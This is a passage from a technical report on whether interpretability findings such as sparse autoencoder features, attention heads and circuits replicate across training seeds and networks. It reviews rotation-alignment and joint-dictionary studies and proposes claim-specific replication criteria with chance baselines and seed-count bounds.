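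The high scores in early and late layers should also be interpreted cautiously, because heads in those layers resembled each other even within one network. A head could therefore score high without having a specific counterpart. Middle-layer heads were the most distinctive, so a score of 0.70 there may be better evidence of a counterpart than a score near 1 in a layer where the heads are nearly identical.

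The researchers also replaced the optimiser Adam with AdamW, which applies weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) separately from the gradient step. This made heads more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in every design without feed-forward blocks, and barely changed next-token prediction. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine which tokens a head attends to, tended to be less stable. Both results fit the idea that unchecked weight growth causes instability, but AdamW could also help in other ways. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more for prediction, though the correlations were small and noisy.

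Bali and colleagues report that the residual stream was more stable across networks than the attention heads were. They measured the residual stream with CKA, which has a different baseline from the head measure, so the two sets of scores aren't on a common scale. The CKA result supports the claim that the networks learn the same space up to rotation. The head scores are partial evidence that the networks learn the same parts, because attention weights show which positions a head attends to but not what it copies from them.

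### One SAE on two networks

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested whether rotated residual streams also contain the same features. This is the paper behind the forum post *Features of SAEs are universal*, and it covers small bracket-checking transformers as well as the nine copies of Pythia-70m. McCann trained an SAE on one network and ran it, unchanged, on another network's activations for the same text. McCann then used Procrustes analysis to fit a rotation from the second network's activations to the first's, applied it, and ran the SAE again.

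Suppose each text's activation is x in the first network and x′ = Qx in the second, where Q is a fixed rotation. The SAE's encoder, trained on the first network, multiplies activations by its learned matrix W. On the second network it computes WQx instead of Wx, so the wrong features become active. Applying R = Qᵀ to the second network's activations first gives WQᵀQx = Wx, so the encoder activates the same features as on the first network.

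| Measurement | Bracket networks | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Average best cosine between the two networks' SAE directions | 0.89 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Explained variance on the second network, no rotation | Negative inside the network | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance on the second network, after rotation | 0.98–0.99 | 0.85–0.99 |
| Correlation of a feature's activity in the two networks, no rotation | 0.03–0.51 | 0.01–0.08 |
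| Correlation of a feature's activity in the two networks, after rotation | 0.27–0.74 | 0.25–0.44 |

The ranges cover different layers or pairs of networks, and the cosines come from intermediate or late layers. McCann concludes that the decoders agree while the encoders fail, and that researchers who report only decoder cosines miss the failure. Li's test with shuffled encoder weights showed that decoder cosines can, in principle, miss such a failure.

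But it doesn't explain these particular numbers. An SAE's decoder must reconstruct activations in the same space that its encoder takes as input. If the second network's activations are a random rotation of the first's, its SAE's directions must also be randomly rotated. With 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the best cosine between the dictionaries should then be about 0.18, not 0.9.

Shared starting weights would explain the high cosines, because SAE directions that barely moved during training would match whatever the networks had learned. McCann doesn't report whether the SAEs had different seeds, and trained the Pythia SAEs on only about 65,000 tokens, compared with 500 million in the runs by Song and colleagues. A direct test would use different SAE seeds and compare the dictionaries again after applying the rotation R to one of them. McCann reports the cosines only without rotation.

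The recovery in explained variance is more convincing, but the test is loose. On the bracket networks, the SAE also explained 94–98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A rotation that only lines up the main axes of variation could therefore produce most of the recovery. The paper has no such control for Pythia. The correlation between individual features' activity is a stricter measure, and it reached only 0.25–0.44 after rotation. The results support the claim that the networks share roughly the same space up to rotation, but they are weaker evidence that the same features recur within it.

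The rotations themselves looked random. For any rotation in d dimensions, its distance from the identity matrix I, which leaves everything in place, is

‖R − I‖ = √(2d − 2 tr R)

where tr R is the sum of R's diagonal entries. A random rotation has a trace near zero, which gives a distance of 32 for 512 dimensions. The measured average was 31.99. This is good evidence that the raw axes of two Pythia networks are unrelated, but a rotation fitted to two unrelated sets of activations would look just as random, so it doesn't show that the fitted rotation is meaningful.

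Networks with almost the same outputs can still differ in how their components contribute to those outputs. Four retrained bracket networks shared the original network's input and output weights, and the outputs of three were within a preset limit of the original's. McCann aligned each retrained network's weights with the original's, then used the original to predict the effects of ablating ten components. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52–0.69, far below the preset threshold of 0.99.

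In *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann, an independent researcher, tests networks with at most 70 million parameters and invites others to repeat the test on models with more than 10 billion. McCann writes that finding a pair of large models for which rotation doesn't improve reconstruction would refute the account. The account can easily pass this test when unrotated reconstruction is worse than guessing the average. McCann also predicts that steering vectors will transfer better after rotation, but the Pythia experiments used only unrotated vectors.

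### Separate answers for what, where and how

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, argues that universality is several questions with different answers. The study compares two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts, such as loops and imports. For each concept, Wilam wrote prompts that use it and prompts where its keyword has another role, for example the word "for" in a comment. At each layer the measure is

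concept fraction = |A without B| / |A|

where A is the set of neurons active on the concept prompts, B is the set active on the keyword prompts, and the bars count neurons. A neuron is active if its activation is larger than 0.5 in absolute value.

The two models ranked concepts by their fractions in a fairly similar order, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. However, the fractions peaked at different depths, around layers 17–19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6–7 of 32 in DeepSeek. For six Python keywords, including "import" and "break", the number of active neurons rose sharply at layers 2–3 in Qwen but stayed near zero until layers 10–12 in DeepSeek.

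The two models may agree on concepts partly because they received the same prompts. Wilam attributes much of a concept's fraction to how ambiguous its keyword is. Running the analysis on untrained copies of the models would show how much agreement the prompts alone produce.

The dozen-layer difference in location is also less certain than it looks, because one fixed cut-off may not suit both models at every layer. Simple classifiers could distinguish the concept from its keyword with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer of Qwen, so the information isn't confined to the late layers. Wilam tested causal effects only in Qwen on Python, where four of seven listed concepts clearly passed. The study therefore supports the claim that the models share a ranking of concepts, but not that they share features or circuits. It still gives researchers a good reason to search all layers of a second model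 before reporting a failed replication.

### Agreement produced by the fit

A fitted rotation can create agreement by chance, just as a fitted linear map can. Suppose two networks have completely unrelated random activations in 512 dimensions. The best rotation, fitted to 5,000 pairs of activations, gives them a cosine similarity of roughly

0.85 · √(512 / 5,000) ≈ 0.27

on those pairs and about zero on new ones, so only the score on new texts counts as evidence.

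A joint dictionary is a single SAE trained on several networks, so that feature 17 is supposed to mean the same thing in each. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) built one in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, before the recent work on language models. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one in *SharedSAE* on four language models of about a billion parameters from different families. Each model has its own encoder and directions, but during training all four models share the same selection of active features, and each model's feature strengths must also help reconstruct the other models' activations. The joint SAE explained 80% of the variance on average, compared with 83% for separate SAEs, and feature strengths from one model explained about 75% of the variance in another.

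Selecting features jointly across networks can make them agree even if the networks have nothing in common. Suppose two networks each assign random scores to 100 features on every token. If the highest-scoring feature is selected separately for each network, the selections match on 1% of tokens. If a joint rule selects the feature with the highest total score, they match on every token. *SPARC* (2025) uses such a joint rule and describes it as structurally enforcing shared activation patterns. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds agreement into the training loss, which is lower when models activate the same features at similar strengths.

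Ognev and colleagues test whether joint feature selection forces models to agree by letting each model select its features alone. With joint selection, the *SPARC* design had higher correlations between models than their own method, SharedSAE. With separate selection, SharedSAE had the higher correlations, and its reconstruction barely changed, while the variance that SPARC explained in Gemma 3 fell from 63% to 25%. The activity of SharedSAE's features also correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as that of separately trained SAEs matched afterwards. Joint selection therefore can't fully explain the agreement, but training still influenced it, because the loss rewarded features that worked for all four models.

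A more demanding check is to freeze the dictionary and apply it to a network it wasn't trained on. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses small trained adapters to translate several models' activations into a common space for one SAE. The SAE explained 86–87% of the variance for the four models it was trained on and 89% for OLMo, for which only a new adapter was trained. OLMo's higher score is a reason for caution. The score is computed in the common space, so the adapter may be moving OLMo's activations to where the SAE reconstructs well, whether or not OLMo has the same features.

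Reconstruction is a similarly weak test in SharedSAE, because a new model gets its own encoder and directions, which is most of what a separate SAE would need. A better test is whether the old labels predict when the features are active in the new model, on texts held out from fitting the connection. An untrained network attached in the same way would provide the baseline. If the labels predicted its features equally well, the agreement would come from the text and the fitting rather than from anything the networks learned.

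## Replication criteria for each kind of claim

Whether a finding has replicated depends on what the researcher claimed. A feature can reappear in a second run but have a different effect when ablated, and two circuits can share few connections but use the same mechanism. Interpretability has no agreed replication standard based on the kind of claim, so the criteria in this section are this report's own proposal. They draw on evidence about SAEs, circuits and retrained networks, and on older practice in psychology and brain imaging.

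Nosek and Errington (2020) argue in *What is replication?* that a study tests whether a claim replicates only if a matching result would raise confidence in the claim and a conflicting result would lower it. This, rather than repeating the original procedure, makes a study a replication. If a conflicting result wouldn't lower confidence, the study only explores how far the claim extends. Retraining an SAE can therefore test the claim that a network has a certain feature, but not the claim that one company's fixed dictionary steers its model well, because a second dictionary could fail without casting doubt on the first.

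### Six claims and their tests

| Claim | What must agree | Allowed transformation | Test | Null baseline | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network has a named feature | Direction, activity and fit of the label | Reordering and positive rescaling | Look for it in SAEs from new seeds, using new text | Rotated dictionaries; SAEs trained on an untrained network | It returns less often than claimed |
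| A list of features is complete | The information in the two lists | Reordering, rescaling and duplicates | Add unmatched features from other seeds and larger dictionaries | Adding random directions | An added feature supplies information the list lacked |
| A subspace carries certain information | The subspace and what a classifier can read from it | Any invertible linear map within the subspace | Fix its dimension, then find it again from new seeds | Random subspaces of the same dimension | Overlap or accuracy is close to the baseline |
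| An edit has a certain effect | The change in output, including side effects | Any change of dictionary that keeps the output change within a stated tolerance | Repeat the edit on new inputs with the matched feature | Random edits of the same size | The error exceeds the tolerance, or random edits do as well |
| A mechanism produces a behaviour | The steps and what each one computes | Exchanging parts that carry out the same step | Swap internal states and run each circuit on the other's inputs | Random circuits of the same size; circuits for a different mechanism | The swaps fail, or a circuit for a different mechanism also passes |
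| A structure recurs across networks | Whatever the claim about one network required | The same, plus a rotation or linear map fitted on other inputs | Search every layer of several networks trained from new seeds | Untrained networks; mismatched inputs | It recurs less often than claimed, allowing for what a new SAE seed alone would miss |

A named feature has to match in both direction and activity because two features can share a direction but activate on different texts. The allowed changes for a named feature don't include rotation, since two SAEs trained on the same network take the same activations as input and should therefore use the same axes. The last row allows a rotation because the axes of separately trained networks are unrelated.

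The completeness test ignores duplicates because surplus features can differ between runs without adding information, as in the artificial test by Song and colleagues. The last row similarly allows for differences caused by retraining the SAE, which Wang and colleagues found can account for much of the apparent difference between two networks.

A result can also be too imprecise to count as evidence for or against replication. Destefanis and colleagues recommend asking whether two effects are compatible within a range stated in advance. They describe a scheme with three verdicts: evidence of replication, evidence against it, and inconclusive. Researchers running small interpretability studies should use the inconclusive verdict often.

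### Rules that apply to every claim

Researchers should write down the claim and the allowed transformation before the second run, because the choice of transformation can determine whether the finding counts as replicated. Personality psychologists had this problem with the five-factor model, which describes personality by five broad traits. *Evaluating Replicability of Factors in the Revised NEO Personality Inventory* (1996) used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a pattern specified in advance, on 229 adults, and the fit was not high. All five factors did appear clearly in Chinese and Japanese data when researchers used a different method, which first rotates the factors towards the expected pattern. The samples differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of the methods, but a researcher who chooses the method after seeing both results can also choose the conclusion. As with separately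 trained networks, a fitted rotation also needs testing on data that weren't used to fit it.

Runs need independent starting points. Researchers who use independent component analysis (ICA) have long dealt with a close relative of the SAE seed problem. ICA separates a recording, such as a brain scan, into statistically independent sources, and most ICA algorithms give different components when run again. The Icasso software, which Himberg and Hyvärinen, in *Icasso*, describe, repeats the analysis many times and groups similar components into clusters. It scores each cluster by

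I = (average similarity within the cluster) − (average similarity to components outside it)

A component scores 1 if it appears identically in every run and resembles no other component. *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder* reports 20 runs of the analysis and cites earlier work that counted components scoring above 0.8 as reliable.

Icasso can vary the random start, the data (by resampling it) or both. Varying the start tests whether the algorithm settles on one answer, and resampling tests whether the answer depends on the particular data collected. Paulo and Belrose, like Song and colleagues, varied only the starting weights, but a claim about what a network represents should also hold for a fresh sample of training text. Himberg and Hyvärinen add that picking the run with the best overall fit gives no information about which of its components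 are reliable. The same is true of choosing an SAE by its explained variance.

Reports should show how the result changes with the matching cut-off. Factor analysis is again instructive, because psychologists compare factors with almost the same arithmetic that SAE researchers use. A factor is a list of loadings, one for each question in a questionnaire, that record how strongly the answers depend on it. Tucker's congruence coefficient for two factors x and y is

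φ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² · Σ yᵢ²)

which is their cosine similarity. Cyril Burt introduced it in 1948, and it became popular through Tucker's *A Method for Synthesis of Factor Analysis Studies* (1951). According to Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, proposed cut-offs range from 0.80 to 0.95 and are mostly rules of thumb. Two empirical studies arrived at 0.85 and 0.95, the later one by comparing the coefficient with expert opinion. Psychologists generally agree that factors below 0.80 don't match, so the 0.7 that is customary for SAEs would count as a failure in their field.

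Neither number carries over unchanged to the other field, because chance levels differ. Lovik and colleagues cite an example in which all the loadings are positive and no reordering of them brings the coefficient below 0.67. For a large SAE dictionary, the best chance match can be as low as 0.16. A single cut-off didn't work even within one questionnaire. When Lovik and colleagues analysed 1,000 overlapping samples from a personality survey, correctly matched factors had coefficients as low as 0.47. In 449 samples, the factors came out in a different order from the first sample.

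Chance levels have to appear beside every score for the same reason. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013), in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*, built such a baseline for ICA by supposing that a failed analysis returns a random rotation of the true components. They also correct for the number of comparisons, which for r subjects with n components each is

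n · r(r − 1)/2

Twelve subjects with 40 components each require 2,640 comparisons, which lowers the significance threshold for declaring a new cluster from 0.05 to about 0.00002. Six SAEs with 16,384 features each would require 245,760 comparisons by the same formula.

Beating chance is necessary but not sufficient. Lovik and colleagues report that congruence coefficients below 0.80 often pass significance tests even when the factors are known to differ. A cosine of 0.3 in 768 dimensions is far above chance, but the two features are still 73 degrees apart. Researchers therefore need both a chance baseline and a similarity threshold high enough to support the claim.

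Agreement between runs also can't replace interventions or tests on new inputs. In the brain recordings that Himberg and Hyvärinen analysed, the most reliable components included eye movements, the heartbeat and a digital watch. All of these were in the data and would return in any careful rerun, but none was brain activity. The component ranked fourth had no known explanation. In an SAE, the equivalent of the watch is a feature that reflects the text and would also appear in an untrained network. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting reconstruction, decoder matching against a null baseline, agreement in activity on held-out data, and a check against known features or downstream effects. For claims about edits and mechanisms, the downstream check should be an intervention such as Li's output test.

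Finally, researchers should vary the analytic choices they could reasonably have made differently. Short et al. (2026), a guide to this practice, observes that such choices are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory. Steegen et al. (2016) named the practice multiverse analysis and demonstrated it on a study of 275 women. The study had reported that fertility affects religiosity in opposite ways for single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). Its analysis depended on choices such as which days of the cycle to count as fertile and whether to count a woman who is dating one partner as single. Steegen et al. repeated the analysis with all 120 consistent combinations of reasonable choices, and only 7 gave a significant result.

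For circuits, Mahale's filability criterion sets a pass mark based on the same idea. Mahale also found that the choices that most affect a circuit need not be the ones that most affect the claim. The combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts accounted for 78.8% of the variance in log circuit size. The evaluation metric accounted for 0.7%, but it changed the written description more than any other setting. Researchers should therefore count how often the claim itself survives across settings. That count isn't a probability, because it depends on which settings they include.

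### How many seeds are enough

Suppose a feature returns in each new run with probability p, independently of the others. It then returns in all of n further runs with probability pⁿ. The 95% lower bound on p is the value at which such a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Further runs, all successful | 95% lower bound on p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
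| 10 | 0.74 |
| 14 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

Five successes out of five are thus enough to say that a feature returns more often than not, but not that it is stable, which Gerasimov and colleagues define as returning in at least 95% of runs. Showing stability requires 59 successes out of 59, or 92 out of 93 if one run fails. The same arithmetic limits claims of absence, since a feature that returns in none of five runs could still have a reappearance probability of 0.45.

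The run in which the researcher found the feature doesn't count towards n, and neither do comparisons among the later runs. Twenty-one SAEs form 210 pairs, but a feature found in the first SAE has only 20 independent chances to reappear. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore treats scores for pairs of seeds as dependent.

The bound also assumes that the researcher chose the feature before seeing whether it returned. In GPT-2, about 6,200 of the 16,384 features were neither stable nor unstable, and they returned in roughly 60% of runs on average. If each had exactly a 60% chance of returning in any run, 7.8% of them (0.6⁵) would return in all five runs. A researcher who searched the dictionary for features that returned every time would find about 480 of these along with the stable ones. With 20 runs, it is unlikely that even one of them would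 return every time. Features chosen because they returned often therefore need new runs to confirm them.

Naming many features in advance creates a milder version of the same problem. For a bound of 0.95 to hold with 95% confidence for all 100 named features, each must be tested at a significance level of 0.05/100, which takes 149 successes out of 149. It's usually more sensible to report a separate bound for each feature and say how many were tested.

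### The two circle dictionaries again

The baseline depends on the claim, as the circle example shows. If the circle lies in a plane within a 512-dimensional activation space, we can compare dictionary A, which has directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, with dictionary B, which has directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees.

The claim that the network has a feature at 0 degrees fails, because the best match in B has a cosine of 0.5. Even a pass would have been weak evidence, because if B's directions were turned by a random angle within the plane, one of them would pass the 0.7 cut-off 76% of the time. To bring chance passes down to 5%, the cut-off would have to be 0.9986, the cosine of 3 degrees. The baseline for a claim about a direction within the plane needs rotations that stay inside the plane. Rotating B at random in all 512 dimensions suits a claim about the plane itself, but here it would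 make chance passes look rare, because almost no rotated direction would come near the plane.

The claim that A's list is complete also fails. Adding B's three directions to A's raises the explained variance from 70.7% to 91.3%, while three random directions from the whole space would add almost nothing.

The claim that the activations lie in a particular plane replicates convincingly. Dictionaries A and B span the same plane, which contains all of the variance, whereas a random plane would capture about 0.4% (2/512). If the activation space had only two dimensions, any two dictionaries would have passed this test, so passing would not have been evidence for the claim.

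An edit does not carry over between A and B. Ablating A's feature at 0 degrees and B's feature at 60 degrees gives an error of 1.53 at the edited layer, on a scale where making no edit scores 1. The circle example includes no behaviour and no second network, so the claims about mechanisms and recurrence don't apply to it.

### An invented SAE report

Real reports make several claims at once. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a team trains an SAE with 16,384 features on a language model's 768-dimensional activations. One feature responds to legal citations, and 12 others respond to particular word openings, such as "Tor". The team writes down five claims with a test for each, then trains a second SAE with a new seed and a new sample of text. Both SAEs explain 89% of the variance.

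| Claim | Required in advance | Result | Chance level | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The citation feature isn't peculiar to one seed | Decoder cosine and activity correlation of at least 0.7 | 0.93 and 0.90 | 0.17 and 0.05 | Replicates |
| Ablating it has the same effect on each text | Output error of at most 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.0 with no edit | Fails |
| Each of the 12 word-opening features isn't peculiar to one seed | The same as for the citation feature | 3 of 12 pass | None of 12 | Fails |
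| The 12 features span a subspace that carries a word's first letter | At least 70% of the new features' squared length inside it; first-letter accuracy of at least 80% in both subspaces | 84% inside; accuracies of 89% and 88% | 1.6%; 15% | Replicates |
| The first dictionary is complete | No more new features reduce its error than random directions do | 1,900 reduce it | 40 | Fails |

The citation feature appears again in the second run, but ablating it doesn't have the same effect. The formula for the error at the edited layer gives a difference of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.93 × 0.90, or about 0.33, for two equally strong features with these similarities, and the later layers in this example barely reduce it. A reader can rely on the second run to learn whether the model distinguishes legal citations, but not to justify swapping one feature for the other in a safety filter.

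The word-opening features show the reverse case, in which the individual features mostly fail to replicate but their subspace does replicate. Raising the cut-off strengthens the negative result for the individual features. The three that passed had cosines of 0.71, 0.72 and 0.74, so none would pass at 0.75, whereas the citation feature's direction passes at any cut-off up to 0.93. The 1.6% baseline for the subspace is 12/768.

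This pair of runs can reject completeness, which requires only solid evidence of missing information, but it can't show that the citation feature is stable. The feature returned once, which gives a lower bound of 0.05 on its probability of reappearing. If the team had claimed that the feature returns in at least 80% of runs, the result would be inconclusive, and the feature would have to return in 13 more runs without a failure to support the claim.

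### Retreating to a weaker claim

When the claim sets the standard, a team seems able to excuse a failed replication by weakening its claim. If the 12 features fail to return, the team can say that it only ever meant the subspace, and if the subspace also fails, that it only meant equal reconstruction. Nosek and Errington call a research programme degenerative when its findings persistently fail to replicate and it keeps narrowing the conditions under which they should hold, until the theory predicts nothing.

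But narrowing a claim can also be progress. Nosek and Errington give the example of Otto Loewi, whose experiment on frog hearts indicated that nerves signal with chemicals. Loewi and other researchers then failed to repeat it. The season explained the failures, because the original experiment used winter frogs and the effect is much harder to show in summer ones. The narrower claim led to a new prediction, which later tests supported.

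The criteria can separate these cases if researchers keep the original failure on record and test the weaker claim on new runs. The weaker claim must also be able to fail. "Both dictionaries explain 89% of the variance" is a poor substitute for a claim about features, because two dictionaries can reconstruct equally well while their feature directions match no better than chance.

Registering all the claims beforehand doesn't fully solve the problem either. If six claims are false and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one passes 26% of the time. The team can avoid this by testing its claims in a fixed order, from weakest to strongest, and stopping at the first failure. It would then report a false claim only if the first false one in the sequence passed, which has at most a 5% chance. In the invented report, the team would test the subspace first, then the individual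 features, then their effects.

### The cost of more runs

The stronger practical objection is that training 59 SAEs, or even 14, takes too much compute for a large model. This is true for some models, and no criterion can make one run as informative as 20. The scheme that Aloqalaa and colleagues review uses the term "coverage" for how much of a study others can feasibly repeat. A team that has enough compute to train SAEs with new seeds at only one layer should limit its claim about stability to that layer.

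Retraining SAEs takes less compute per feature than the table suggests, however, because one set can be used to test every feature in the dictionary. It therefore makes sense for the groups that publish SAE collections to train several seeds for a few layers and share them. They should keep some of those SAEs private at first, so that researchers who pick a feature for its record in the public runs can test it on runs they haven't seen.

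Rejecting a weak claim also takes few runs. A team that requires 14 successes out of 14 can stop at the first failure, which will take two runs on average if the feature returns only half the time. Only features that keep returning need all 14 runs. The team shouldn't save money by training each SAE for less time, though, because short runs could make a stable feature look unstable.

Some claims need no retraining. A company that uses one fixed dictionary to steer its model has to test the edit on new inputs and against random edits of the same size, but it doesn't need to test other seeds. Li's layer rule can screen feature pairs with little compute before the output test. Teams can also sample analytic choices. Few could run Mahale's 15,840 combinations, but changing the metric, the ablation method and the prompts one at a time takes only a handful of extra analyses. This approach will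 miss effects that appear only when two settings change together.
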